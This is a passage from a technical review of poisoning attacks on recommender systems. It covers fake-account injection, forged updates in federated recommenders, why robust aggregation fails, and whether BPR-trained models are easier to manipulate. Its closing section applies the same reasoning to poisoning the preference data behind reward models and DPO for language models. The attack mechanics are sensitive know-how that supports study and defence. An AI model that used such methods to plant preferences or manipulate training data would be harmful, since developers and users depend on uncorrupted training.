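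*IndirectAD* (November 2025) promotes the target through a second item, called the trigger, which the intended users could easily come to like. Every fake account interacts with both items. In the shop, the publisher of the novel might pick the boots as the trigger, so that users who move towards the boots also move towards the novel. To choose the trigger, the attacker tries one optimisation step for each candidate item and picks the one whose attack objective improves most. The attacker then solves the nested problem with an objective that adds the trigger's promotion to the target's.

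Under BPR, a trigger would act as a filler that all the fake accounts share, so their pulls on the target would add up in the same direction. The experiments do not test this, because none of the three victim models (WRMF, ItemAE and Mult-VAE) was trained with BPR.

The tests covered Amazon books, Amazon art supplies, Steam video games and MovieLens-1M. The surrogate was trained on half the data. With fake users at 0.05%, the target's hit ratio at 20 rose in all twelve combinations of dataset and victim model, while Tang's attack usually had no effect. But the effects were small. On the book data, the hit ratio rose from zero to 0.381% on WRMF, 0.095% on ItemAE and 0.476% on Mult-VAE.

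Every figure in that row is a multiple of 0.0952%, or one user in 1,050, so the target group apparently had about 1,050 users, and the attack reached four, one and five of them. The book data have 21,965 users, far fewer than the Amazon-Book data behind the pull-and-push estimate. The budget is a percentage of half the users, so 0.05% meant five fake accounts on the book data and one on MovieLens-1M.

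On MovieLens-1M, the single fake account raised Mult-VAE's hit ratio from 7.04% to 7.25%, an increase small enough that it could be due to chance. The clean model appears twice in the results, once beside each budget, with hit ratios of 6.41% and 7.04%. The difference between these two measurements, both without an attack, is three times the fake account's apparent effect.

The comparison with Tang's attack is also shaky. Two tests used the book data, WRMF as the victim, randomly chosen target users and fake users at 0.05%. In the first, Tang's attack scored zero and the two-item attack 0.012%. In the second, they scored 0.153% and 0.186%, with standard deviations of 0.031 and 0.049, so the two-item attack's lead was smaller than its own standard deviation. With fake users at 0.1%, the lead in the second test was clearer, with 0.738% for the two-item attack and 0.306% for Tang's.

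The results depend on which users the attack targets. The 0.381% on WRMF came from a group of users with similar histories, whereas the 0.012% came from randomly chosen users. When users share tastes, the attacker can find one trigger that suits them all. In a test of trigger selection on the book data, the attack raised the target item's hit ratio to 0.36%, but the item's average rank stayed at about 20,340 among 20,679 items. The item entered a few users' lists and remained near the bottom for nearly everyone else.

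Choosing the trigger by optimisation worked better than choosing it by its current popularity with the target group (1.14% against 0.53% on WRMF at 0.1%). Hit ratios stayed between 0.95% and 1.04% as the weight on the trigger's promotion went from 90% to 10% of the objective, which suggests that the attack's effect comes mostly from recording the two items together.

### Offline tests and deployed systems

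All of these experiments add fake accounts to a fixed public dataset, train a model once and read off its top $K$ items. A deployed recommender differs at each stage, and it may filter out some of the fake accounts before training. When Fang and colleagues removed accounts that a trained classifier had flagged as fake, the hit ratio of their attack on Yelp fell from 0.2262 to 0.0474 at an attack size of 0.5%, and from 0.5429 to 0.3968 at 3%. Offline figures without filtering can therefore be several times too high for small attacks.

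A platform also retrains its model, and genuine users respond to what it recommends. If users shown the target item ignore it, their other purchases keep producing triples in which BPR can sample it as the negative item and lower its score. If some buy it, their purchases keep raising its score after the fake accounts have stopped. A platform that trains only on recent data will eventually drop the fake interactions from its training set. A single offline run captures none of these effects, some of which help the attacker.

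Many platforms pass a first model's candidates to a second model, which ranks them using price, text, stock or recent sales. In such a system, the hit ratio measures exposure under the first model alone, and a place in that model's top 50 only makes the target eligible for display. The second model might drop the target because of factors missing from the attacker's surrogate, or rank it higher because it was also trained on fake clicks.

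The tests were also too small to show how many fake accounts an attacker would need on a large platform. With 50 million users, 0.05% is 25,000 accounts, though by the pull-and-push estimate far fewer could be enough if the catalogue is sparse. In its discussion, IndirectAD lists the cost of accounts, bot detection and checks on the timing of interactions as obstacles that the experiments left out, and warns against treating the benchmark results as evidence about industrial platforms.

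## Forged updates in federated recommenders

An attacker who injects fake histories has to rely on the platform's training to raise the target item's score. Federated recommendation moves part of that training onto users' devices, so an attacker who controls some of those devices can skip the fake histories and send forged model updates directly to the server.

### What the server receives

In a federated matrix factorisation model, the server holds the item embeddings, while each device holds its owner's history and embedding. In each training round, the server sends the current item embeddings to some of the devices. Each of these devices draws BPR triples from its own history, updates its owner's embedding locally and uploads a gradient for every item in those triples. The server sums or averages the uploads and adjusts the item embeddings. This protects privacy and also blocks most attacks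 that compute fake histories, because they rely on seeing other people's interactions.

For a triple of user $u$, positive item $i$ and negative item $j$, an honest device uploads

$$g_i = -w\,p_u, \qquad g_j = w\,p_u, \qquad w = 1-\sigma(s_{ui}-s_{uj})$$

As in central training, the weight $w$ keeps each triple's contribution shorter than the user's embedding, $p_u$. Apart from regularisation and privacy noise, every gradient from one device is also a multiple of $p_u$. A forged upload, however, can have any length and direction.

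In the imaginary shop, the novel scores 0.28 for Ana and the boots score 0.82. Ana's embedding has length 1.02, so an honest device with her tastes can contribute a gradient of at most that length to an item from one triple. With a step size of 0.1 and a server that sums uploads, a forged gradient of length 5.3 along her embedding would raise the novel's score to match the boots' in one round. The server cannot check the honest limit directly because it never sees the user embedding $p_u$.

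Averaging dilutes a forged upload, but the attacker can scale it up to compensate. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single device that knows the other uploads can make a plain average zero by sending the negative of their sum. By the same argument, it could set the average to any vector.

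The attacker also avoids the nested optimisation problem. A fake history has to be designed before training, whereas a malicious device receives the latest item embeddings whenever the server selects it and can adjust its updates. But the attacker can no longer observe the genuine users, so it has to guess where their embeddings lie to raise the target's score for them. The published attacks differ mainly in how they estimate these embeddings. Many also constrain the forged updates to resemble honest ones.

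### FedRecAttack: guessing users from public traces

*FedRecAttack* comes closest to the BPR setting, because its recommender is matrix factorisation and honest devices minimise the BPR loss. The attacker knows the model's structure, its learning rate and the public part of each user's history, such as likes or comments. By default, 1% of the history is public, which is one film for the average MovieLens-100K user.

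The attacker estimates the hidden user embeddings by holding the item embeddings fixed and minimising the BPR loss on the public interactions alone. Suppose Ana's only public interaction is with the tent. Starting from zero, the first step moves her estimated embedding along the tent's embedding minus the average of the other four items' embeddings, which is (0.45, −0.35). This direction has a cosine of 0.65 with her real embedding. If Carla's only public interaction is with the lamp, her first step points along (−0.43, 0.53), with a cosine of 0.71. These estimates are crude, but they distinguish Ana, the camper, from Carla, the reader.

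The attacker then computes the gradient of the margin objective, which compares the target with the last item in each estimated list, and the malicious devices upload this gradient in portions. The gradient sums contributions from all the estimated users whose lists the target has not entered, whereas an honest upload reflects one person's preferences. The attacker plans only one round ahead because the effect on later rounds depends on honest uploads, which the attacker cannot predict.

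With 5% malicious devices, the target hit ratio at 5 rose from zero to 0.940 on MovieLens-100K, 0.966 on MovieLens-1M and 0.984 on Steam-200K. Increasing the share of public interactions to 10% on MovieLens-100K raised the ratio to 0.991. With no public interactions, the ratio was zero on all three datasets.

The hit ratio on MovieLens-100K jumped between 2% and 3% malicious devices. It was 0.0011 (one user in 943) with 1%, 0.0043 with 2%, and 0.69 with 3%. The pull-and-push estimate may explain the jump. One pass through the data gives the target about 59 honest pushes. When the target draws level with a strong competitor, each push has a weight of 0.5, so together they amount to about 30 full-strength updates. The experiment caps each forged item gradient at length 1, so if user embeddings also have length 1, it takes about 30 malicious devices, or 3.1%, to cancel the pushes. Doing the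 same with fake accounts would take 111, because under BPR the weight of their pulls has fallen to 0.27 by that point. The estimate's close match to the observed threshold is partly luck, since real embeddings vary in length and direction.

The same experiments also directly tested ordinary data poisoning by injecting fake histories into the BPR-trained model. The table shows target hit ratios at 5.

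| Data and malicious share | Random fillers | Bandwagon | Most popular fillers | *FedRecAttack* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, 5% | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0011 | 0.9400 |
| MovieLens-100K, 10% | 0.0011 | 0.0000 | 0.0032 | 0.9507 |
| MovieLens-1M, 5% | 0.0002 | 0.0000 | 0.0393 | 0.9659 |
| MovieLens-1M, 10% | 0.0002 | 0.0010 | 0.1358 | 0.9689 |
| Steam-200K, 5% | 0.0024 | 0.0702 | 0.7165 | 0.9835 |
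| Steam-200K, 10% | 0.0029 | 0.8829 | 0.8349 | 0.9864 |

Fake histories worked far better on the sparse Steam data than on the MovieLens data, as the estimate predicts. By the same estimate, 1.1% fake users should be enough on Steam, but with random fillers even 10% achieved almost nothing. Popular fillers succeeded, presumably because they place the fake users near the average genuine user. Under BPR, then, whether the pulls reach genuine users depends on the choice of fillers.

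### PipAttack: making the target look popular

*PipAttack* assumes the attacker cannot see individual interactions, only public signs of which items are popular, such as sales counts. The attack has two aims. The first, explicit promotion, is to raise the target's predicted score for the malicious users, in the hope that it will also rise for similar genuine users. The second is to move the target's embedding towards those of popular items, which share a direction. To do this, the attacker trains a small classifier to predict an item's popularity level from its embedding, then adjusts the target's embedding until the classifier places it in the top level.

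The target was the least popular item in each dataset. With 10% malicious devices on MovieLens-1M (about 600) and 5% on the Amazon phone data (about 660), its hit ratio at 5 reached 100%. In tests with 20% malicious devices, removing explicit promotion made the attack much weaker on both datasets. Removing the popularity part still allowed it to reach 100%, but much later than the full attack, in the 17th epoch after the attack began on MovieLens and the 14th on Amazon. Popularity seems to matter more when there are fewer malicious devices. *FedRecAttack* re-ran the attack with 10% malicious devices on MovieLens-1M and reported a hit ratio of zero for explicit promotion alone and 0.951 for the full attack.

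In *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) write that the attack in *PipAttack* exploits the way popular items cluster under the BPR loss. The original experiments do not support that description, because they train neural collaborative filtering (NCF), which replaces the dot product with a small neural network, using binary cross-entropy loss. *PipAttack* mentions BPR only in a remark that other losses are applicable and "behave similarly". The remark is plausible, since the popularity direction appears under several losses, but the experiments do not test it.

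Results on the attack's side effects also conflict. *PipAttack* reports competitive recommendation accuracy under attack, but in the re-run, the share of held-out items that appeared in users' top ten fell from 0.594 to 0.438. However, the three other attacks in that comparison all ended between 0.43 and 0.45, whether the malicious share was 10% or 40%, even though none of them promoted the target at all at 10%. Such a uniform drop may mean that the clean figure comes from a different base model. *Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder loss on MovieLens-1M, from 7.83% to 7.15%, with only 0.1% malicious devices.

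### A-hum: guessing with no data at all

*Poisoning Deep Learning Based Recommender Model in Federated Learning Scenarios* (Rong, He and Chen, 2022) describes attacks that don't use even the public information. The simpler one, A-ra, draws stand-in user embeddings at random from a normal distribution centred on zero and uploads gradients that raise the target item's score for these stand-in users.

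Some genuine users' devices draw the target as a negative item, and their honest uploads keep pushing its score down. Rong and colleagues call these people hard users. A-hum, short for "attack with hard user mining", makes the random user embeddings resemble hard users by adjusting them with gradient descent until the model predicts a low score for the target. It then computes the forged gradients.

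Both attacks reached hit ratios near 100% within a few epochs, using 0.5% malicious devices on MovieLens-1M (about 30) and 0.1% on Amazon's digital music data (about 17). They differed at 0.1% on MovieLens-1M (six devices), where A-hum's hit ratio at 5 peaked at 1.0 and ended at 0.573, while A-ra's peaked at 0.451 and ended at 0.230. Honest training was evidently undoing the attack by the end. With four negatives per positive, a film serves as a negative roughly 860 times per pass, so it is surprising that six devices still had any effect.

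The shared neural network probably explains much of it. In NCF the devices also upload gradients for the network's weights, which affect every user's scores. *FedRecAttack* remarks that poisoning a learned network may be simpler and more effective than poisoning item embeddings. Matrix factorisation has no such network, and A-ra's guess should fail altogether there. If user embeddings are drawn symmetrically around zero, $p$ is as likely as $-p$. Any change that raises the target's score for one lowers it equally for the other, so the average score stays at zero whatever the target's embedding is.

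Rong and colleagues state that their attacks remain valid under BPR, but they ran their experiments with cross-entropy. They also extend the claim to other models only if those models learn the scoring function with a deep network. Their results therefore do not show that six devices could control a dot-product model trained with BPR.

### Why robust averaging fails item by item

An established defence against forged updates in general federated learning is to replace the average with a rule that tolerates outliers. Norm clipping shortens any upload longer than a threshold. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value in each position, and the trimmed mean discards the extremes and averages the rest. Krum keeps the one upload most similar to the others, while Multi-Krum averages several such uploads. Bulyan selects uploads in a similar way and then takes a trimmed mean of them.

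*PipAttack* tested its attack against defences including Bulyan and the trimmed mean on MovieLens-1M, with 20% malicious devices. The target item's hit ratio stayed at 100% under both.

Zhang and colleagues explain why aggregation rules such as the median protect recommenders less well, using matrix factorisation with BPR as the local loss. In an image classifier, every device updates every parameter. In a recommender, a device sends gradients only for the items it used, so the server has to apply the rule to each item separately. The median tolerates malicious uploads for an item as long as they are fewer than half of the total, so if $\tilde n$ malicious devices and $x$ honest ones send gradients for the item, it fails when $\tilde n > x$. On Steam, 5% malicious devices means 197 devices, and 97% of the games have fewer than 200 interactions.

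That count leaves out the devices that draw an item as a negative. With one negative per positive, these devices add about 22 honest uploads per item on Steam, which changes little, but about 270 on MovieLens-1M. There, 5% malicious devices (318) would outnumber the honest uploads only for films with fewer than about 48 viewers, a group that includes obscure promotion targets.

Zhang and colleagues exploited this weakness in an untargeted attack, which aims to ruin recommendations rather than promote an item. With 3% malicious devices and plain averaging, accuracy fell by 47% to 98% across the datasets and versions of the attack. With 5%, performance also dropped sharply under the median and under norm clipping. Against a graph-based federated recommender with 10% malicious devices, the median did worse than the plain average because it tends to select the malicious value, whereas an average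 dilutes it.

Promotion attacks can also make progress without a majority. Suppose 20 of 100 uploads are forged and lie far to one side, while the 80 honest values are spread evenly around zero. The median of all 100 then falls at the 62nd or 63rd percentile of the honest values, which shifts the update slightly in the attacker's direction. The median limits the size of each shift, but the shifts accumulate if they have the same sign every round.

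### Attacks and defences since 2025

Newer attacks need fewer devices or target particular users. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (2025) describes PIECK, which identifies popular items by tracking changes in their embeddings during training, so the attacker no longer needs public sales figures. One version makes the target item resemble the popular items, and another uses the popular items to approximate user embeddings. *DARTS* (2025) extends targeted attacks to federated sequential recommenders and finds that earlier methods have only limited effect there. It also proposes a defence inspired by the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all uploads.

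Yan and colleagues promote an item to one group of users while keeping it away from everyone else. The group consists of people who have interacted with every item on a list the attacker chooses, for example medicines that older customers buy. Their attack, Spattack, simulates embeddings for members and non-members, then raises the target for the first and lowers it for the second. (Zhang and colleagues gave their untargeted attack the same name.)

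The comparison with earlier attacks used NCF and cross-entropy. Malicious devices made up 0.1% of the total on MovieLens-1M (six devices) and 0.2% on Steam (seven or eight). The table shows the percentage of each group with the target item in their top five.

| Attack | MovieLens-1M, chosen group | MovieLens-1M, others | Steam, chosen group | Steam, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FedRecAttack* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
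| *PipAttack* | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A-hum | 100 | 100 | 100 | 9.6 |
| PIECK, popularity version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PIECK, user-approximation version | 100 | 58.4 | 27.9 | 0.3 |
| Spattack | 100 | 3.8 | 100 | 6.3 |

The zeros for *FedRecAttack* are consistent with its own threshold, since six devices are far fewer than it needs. The 100% figures can be less impressive than they look. On MovieLens-100K, the percentages for the chosen group include 42.86, 71.43 and 85.71, all sevenths, so the group probably had only seven members. By the same reasoning, the Steam group probably had 61.

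Yan and colleagues also ran their attack against seven defences. The first column of results below gives the share of the chosen group whose top five included the target item on MovieLens-1M. The second gives the share of all other users whose top ten included it on Steam.

| Defence | MovieLens-1M, chosen group | Steam, others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 57.7 |
| Norm clipping | 60.4 | 11.0 |
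| Median | 0 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 100 | 58.5 |
| Krum | 100 | 100 |
| Multi-Krum | 89.7 | 29.7 |
| Bulyan | 76.9 | 100 |
| PIECK's defence | 61.5 | 25.2 |

Only the median stopped the attack on MovieLens-1M, and it became ineffective once the malicious share reached 1%. On Steam, the chosen group's top-ten exposure was 100% under every defence, and under the median, Krum and Bulyan the item also spread to everyone else. Yan and colleagues attribute such amplification to filtering that weakens the few honest updates an item receives. The median also reduced the recommender's hit ratio at 10 on Steam from 7.86% to 6.21%. Because the median was the best defence on MovieLens-1M but among the worst on Steam, a platform would need to know how dense its data are before choosing a rule.

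### Are shares of 5% realistic?

*FedRecAttack* calls the 10% share of malicious devices that *PipAttack* requires close to impractical, but its own default is 5%, a hundred times the smallest share of fake accounts in *IndirectAD*. On a platform with 50 million users, 5% is 2.5 million devices. Zhang and colleagues argue that malicious devices are easy to add where anyone can register an account. That is plausible for a handful of accounts, but millions of new ones joining the training would be easy to notice.

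The share of devices an attacker controls may also mislead, for the same reason as with fake accounts. By the pull-and-push estimate, the attacker needs forged uploads equal to about half the average number of interactions per item. That is 135 devices on MovieLens-1M (2.2%), 11 on Steam (0.3%) and 15 on Amazon-Book (0.01%). A result at 5% may therefore overstate the share needed on a large platform, though the estimate is optimistic for the attacker because it assumes that all users have similar tastes.

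Robust averaging, by contrast, becomes less vulnerable as the share of malicious devices falls. If 0.1% of Steam's devices were malicious instead of 5%, the attacker would have about four, which could outvote the honest devices only on games that almost nobody had touched.

Published results also disagree on how many devices an attacker needs. In Yan and colleagues' test, *PipAttack* reached every user of MovieLens-1M with six devices, while the original *PipAttack* experiments started at about 600 devices and took up to 40 epochs. The two tests used different implementations, and neither varied the server's aggregation formula or the size of the forged updates enough to show which caused the gap.

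## Are pairwise-trained models easier to manipulate than others?

Two tests of the same attack on the same dataset can differ a hundredfold in the number of devices needed, so comparing figures from different papers will not show whether one training loss is weaker than another. Attackers clearly don't need BPR, since Tang and colleagues' fake users promoted items on six models trained without it, and *IndirectAD* had some success on three of those models with far fewer accounts. The narrower claim is that BPR makes promotion easier. *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023) states that matrix factorisation trained with BPR "is not robust", but it means robustness to small changes in the learned parameters, which fake users cannot make directly.

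A fair test would change only the training loss, keeping the data, model and attack the same, and would tune each version to similar accuracy. If every version receives the same fake histories, the test measures how much the model learns from them under each loss. If the attacker computes new histories for each loss, it measures the worst that an informed attacker could do. Tests of either kind are rare, and the clearest one uses forged updates in a federated recommender.

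### Swapping the loss in a federated recommender

*Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations* (2025) introduced PIECK, the attack that finds popular items by tracking how their embeddings change during training. Its main experiments use binary cross-entropy, but another experiment compares it with BPR, using federated matrix factorisation on MovieLens-100K with 5% malicious devices. The table shows percentages for lists of ten recommendations.

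| Attack | Target hit ratio, cross-entropy | Target hit ratio, BPR | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, BPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.00 | 57.16 | 57.26 |
| PIECK, popularity version | 87.47 | 83.14 | 57.69 | 57.48 |
| PIECK, user-approximation version | 93.39 | 90.21 | 57.69 | 56.95 |

The clean models are almost equally accurate, so differences in accuracy don't make the comparison unfair. BPR was slightly harder to manipulate, by 3 to 4 percentage points, or 30 to 40 of the dataset's 943 users. A gap that small could be noise, since there is no measure of the spread between runs. The order also held in only some conditions. It reversed when honest devices used the paper's own defence, with the popularity version reaching 4.67% under BPR and 1.25% under cross-entropy.

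The experiment also provides little evidence about attacks that use fake histories. Malicious devices compute their own gradients, so changing the loss mainly affects what the honest devices upload. When an attacker injects fake accounts instead, the loss also determines how strongly the model learns from the false preferences, which the experiment doesn't test.

Other settings affected the hit ratio far more than the loss did. With ten negatives per positive instead of one, the popularity version's hit ratio under cross-entropy fell from 87.47% to 30.75%, while the recommender's accuracy hardly changed. Replacing the dot product with a neural network (NCF) raised both versions' hit ratios to 100%. A-ra reached 100% on the neural network and at most 0.11% on matrix factorisation across three datasets, as expected given its reliance on the shared network.

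### Why the losses may behave alike

A simple model gives a reason to expect small differences. Suppose that all users have the same tastes, so each item $i$ has a single score $s_i$, and let $n_i$ be its number of interactions, including fake ones. Ignore regularisation, and let every item's score settle instead of holding the competitor's fixed. Under BPR with uniform negatives, the updates between items $i$ and $j$ cancel when

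$$n_i\,\big(1-\sigma(s_i-s_j)\big) = n_j\,\big(1-\sigma(s_j-s_i)\big) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s_i-s_j = \ln\frac{n_i}{n_j}$$

Binary cross-entropy raises item $i$'s score $s_i$ with weight $1-\sigma(s_i)$ for each interaction and lowers it with weight $\sigma(s_i)$ each time the sampler draws the item as a negative. With one uniform negative per interaction, the sampler draws each item about $\bar n$ times, where $\bar n$ is the average number of interactions per item. The score then settles at $s_i = \ln(n_i/\bar n)$, so the gap between two items is again $\ln(n_i/n_j)$. A softmax loss over the whole catalogue produces the same gap because it matches each item's predicted share to its observed share. Squared error over all cells sets $s_i$ to the fraction of users who chose the item, which changes the scale but keeps the items in the same order.

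In this model, the target ranks equally with a competitor when it has as many interactions, whichever loss the platform uses. Any real difference between the losses must therefore come from what the model omits, such as users with different tastes, regularisation and unfinished training. This derivation is only an illustration, and the published experiments do not test it. Lin and colleagues relate the losses in another way, by rewriting BPR as a pointwise loss whose "items" are pairs, each with the embedding $q_i - q_j$, so BPR amounts to cross-entropy on a much larger catalogue.

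The missing experiment with fake histories would be easy to run, because researchers already train the same model with different losses to compare accuracy. *SimpleX* (2021) did this for matrix factorisation with BPR, cross-entropy, softmax and other losses, and found BPR strong on Gowalla but weak on Amazon-Books and Yelp2018. *BSL* (2023) makes a similar comparison and proposes a softmax variant designed to tolerate noise in both positives and negatives. But random noise doesn't consistently favour one item, while fake accounts all support the same target, so a loss that tolerates noise won't necessarily tolerate an attack. *FedRecAttack* claims that its attack also works with cross-entropy and hinge losses, but its own base recommender uses BPR.

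### CLeaR: BPR with and without a contrastive loss

The most extensive comparison involving BPR comes from *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks*, the paper that introduced the CLeaR attack. It compares LightGCN trained with BPR alone against four models that add a contrastive loss to BPR: SSL4Rec, SGL, SimGCL and XSimGCL. The contrastive loss, known as InfoNCE, uses two slightly altered versions of every embedding, for example with some of the graph's links removed or some noise added:

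$$\mathcal{L}_{cl} = -\sum_{p}\ln\frac{e^{z'_p\cdot z''_p/\tau}}{\sum_{n}e^{z'_p\cdot z''_n/\tau}}$$

Here $p$ and $n$ run over all users and items, $z'_p$ and $z''_p$ are the two versions of $p$'s embedding, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates similar embeddings. The numerator pulls the two versions of each embedding together, and the denominator pushes each embedding away from all the others, which spreads users and items more evenly through the space. The training loss is BPR plus 0.1 times this term, so the experiment tests the effect of adding a second loss to BPR, not of replacing BPR with another loss.

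The attacker had full knowledge of the model and added fake users equal to 1% of the genuine ones, each with a history no longer than the average user's. The targets were ten randomly chosen items from the least popular 80% of the catalogue. The table shows the target hit ratio at 50 under CLeaR, averaged over ten runs. The chance column shows the hit ratio of an item placed at random in each user's ranking, which is 50 divided by the number of items.

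| Dataset | Chance | LightGCN (BPR alone) | SSL4Rec | SGL | SimGCL | XSimGCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DouBan | 0.0014 | 0.0023 | 0.0181 | 0.0101 | 0.0159 | 0.0100 |
| Epinions | 0.0007 | 0.0095 | 0.0556 | 0.0415 | 0.0342 | 0.0470 |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.0143 | 0.0024 | 0.0046 | 0.0052 | 0.0084 | 0.0050 |
| Yelp | 0.0013 | 0.00003 | 0.00026 | 0.00020 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |

LightGCN had the lowest hit ratio on every dataset. On Epinions, which has 75,887 users, the attack placed a target item in the recommendation lists of about 720 users when the model was trained with BPR alone, compared with 2,600 to 4,200 users for the contrastive models.

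CLeaR is designed to attack contrastive models. Part of its objective spreads the embeddings even more evenly, and the rest pushes the target above the last item in each user's list. But this design doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because LightGCN also had the lowest hit ratio under each of the eight other attacks in the comparison, on all four datasets. With random fake users on Epinions, for example, its hit ratio was 0.0042 and the others' were between 0.0082 and 0.0161. Under CLeaR, two other recommenders without a contrastive loss, GMF and NGCF, had hit ratios close to LightGCN's (0.0066 and 0.0100 on Epinions), which is further evidence that the extra loss accounts for the difference.

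The ordering of the models is less clear by NDCG at 50, the other measure of attack success. Under the bandwagon attack on Epinions, LightGCN scored 0.0362, higher than three of the four contrastive models. But the NDCG figures are hard to interpret because several are far larger than the matching hit ratios (0.0100 against 0.0011 in one case). Under the usual definition with ten targets, NDCG can be at most about 2.2 times the hit ratio.

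Most of the hit ratios are also very low. On MovieLens-1M and Yelp, the targets were still less visible than a randomly ranked item in all five models. LightGCN's hit ratio on Yelp amounts to less than one of the 31,668 users. A model with ten times that exposure is more vulnerable in relative terms, but the attack would be useless to a seller on either one. Only the results on Epinions, and to some extent DouBan, show a difference that an attacker would notice.

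An attacker also does not need to know that the platform uses a contrastive loss. On DouBan, fake users computed with a LightGCN surrogate reached a hit ratio of 0.0171 on SSL4Rec, compared with 0.0181 when the attacker knew the model.

### The explanation from clustering

The CLeaR paper attributes the difference to the way BPR clusters users with popular items and pushes unpopular ones away. A target from the bottom 80% of the catalogue therefore starts far from nearly all users. The contrastive loss breaks up the cluster, which helps a recommender show niche items but also brings the attacker's target closer to genuine users.

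The gradient that the paper prints in support of this argument mistakenly multiplies $q_i - q_j$ by $\sigma$ of the score gap instead of $1-\sigma$. At a gap of −4, the printed factor would give a wrongly ordered triple a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.98, so training would barely correct the worst ordering mistakes. The error does not change the direction of the movement, which is all that the argument about clustering depends on.

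The paper also offers a proof that the contrastive loss flattens the spectrum of the embeddings, meaning that it spreads the variation over many directions instead of a few. The proof derives an upper bound on the loss in terms of singular values and treats minimising the bound as equivalent to minimising the loss. That step does not follow, and the bound is very loose. If the two versions of each embedding nearly coincide, as the proof assumes, one term of the bound is at least $N^2/d$, where $N$ is the number of users and items and $d$ is the embedding size, while the quantity it replaces is at most $N$. For Epinions with 64-dimensional embeddings, the term is more than 2,000 times larger than that quantity. The measured spectra are better evidence. In plots for two datasets, LightGCN's singular values drop sharply after the first few, while those of the contrastive models decline more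 gradually.

However, Lin and colleagues found that XSimGCL's strongest item pattern matched item popularity about as closely as LightGCN's did. The contrastive term may shrink the popularity pattern relative to the other patterns, but it doesn't remove it.

### When clustering helps the attacker

The same clustering can also help the attacker. A target that gathers enough fake interactions should join the popular items and, like them, end up close to most users. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* says BPR intrinsically produces this geometry, but *PipAttack* exploited it in a model trained with cross-entropy.

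CLeaR's own experiments give little support to this route. On Yelp, where the average item has 41 interactions, 317 fake users should have made each target far more popular than average. The pull-and-push estimate gives nearly eight pulls for every push from these users, yet LightGCN recommended the targets to almost nobody. Popular fillers hardly helped either. LightGCN's hit ratio was slightly higher under the bandwagon attack than under random fake users on three datasets, but about half as high on Epinions.

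One possible reason is that all the fake accounts share the same ten targets. The model can satisfy their triples by aligning the fake accounts and the targets along a direction that no genuine user's embedding shares. Epinions is an extreme case because its average user has only 6.7 interactions, fewer than the ten targets. CLeaR's procedure has each fake account interact with all the targets and use the rest of its allowance for fillers. It is unclear how the experiment dealt with this, but accounts with few or no fillers would have little connection to genuine users. A contrastive loss might then help the attacker by pushing this isolated group apart and scattering the targets among the other users and items. The published results neither confirm nor rule this out.

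*FedRecAttack*'s experiments suggest that the popularity route needs more fake users. On Steam, the bandwagon attack mostly failed against a BPR-trained model with 5% fake users and succeeded with 10%. One would expect such a jump if clustering keeps a target item out of recommendations until it is popular enough and then shows it to almost everyone. In CLeaR's tests with 1% to 5% fake users, LightGCN's hit ratio stayed fairly stable. The two studies used different models and datasets, so the threshold could lie above 5%. If so, BPR alone would be safer against small attacks but not large ones.

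### Follow-up studies disagree

*When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same group, follows up the CLeaR result. When random fake users were added to DouBan, Epinions and Gowalla, the target items again gained less exposure in LightGCN than in the contrastive models, while overall accuracy held steady. Wang and colleagues report the stronger attacks only for the contrastive models, so the paper does not repeat the full comparison with BPR alone.

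The new figures are also much lower than the old ones. The table shows CLeaR's target hit ratio at 50 in both papers.

| Dataset and model | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DouBan, SSL4Rec | 0.0181 | 0.0018 |
| DouBan, SGL | 0.0101 | 0.0030 |
| DouBan, XSimGCL | 0.0100 | 0.0036 |
| Epinions, SSL4Rec | 0.0556 | 0.0224 |
| Epinions, SGL | 0.0415 | 0.0246 |
| Epinions, XSimGCL | 0.0470 | 0.0164 |

The 2025 version of Epinions is smaller, but DouBan has the same numbers of users, items and interactions in both papers. The embedding size rose from 64 to 128, and the number of graph layers from two to three. On DouBan, SSL4Rec went from the most vulnerable of the contrastive models to the least, and its new hit ratio is below the 0.0023 that LightGCN had in the first paper. So changes in settings can matter as much as the presence of a contrastive loss.

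Adding a contrastive loss evidently does not make every recommender easier to manipulate. A different group, Zhao and colleagues, tested DDSP and two other optimised attacks on three datasets. The target hit ratio was lower for CL4SRec, the contrastive version of SASRec, than for SASRec in seven of the nine comparisons. CLeaR itself did worse against CL4SRec on all three datasets. Both models train with cross-entropy, however, and the surrogate had SASRec's architecture, which may have favoured attacks on SASRec.

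The order of models from easiest to hardest to manipulate can reverse between datasets. In the RAPU experiments, LightGCN was the easiest model to manipulate on Amazon Instant Video but the hardest on the much denser MovieLens-100K. A conclusion about BPR drawn from one dataset could therefore easily be reversed on another.

### Poisoned comparisons in reward models

Developers of language models use the same loss to learn from human judgements. A labeller reads two responses to a prompt and marks the better one, and a reward model learns to give that response a higher score. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

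$$-\ln\sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is the BPR loss with the prompt in place of the user and the responses in place of the items. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the reward model and applies the same function to the language model's own probabilities, relative to those of a reference model.

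For an attacker, the main difference between a pairwise recommender and a model trained on preference data is who chooses the losing item. In a recommender, a fake account supplies only the positive item, and the sampler picks the negative, usually an obscure item that users would never have seen anyway. In preference data, whoever supplies the comparison controls both responses and can write two that differ only in the attribute they want to promote, so the model learns exactly that preference from each pair.

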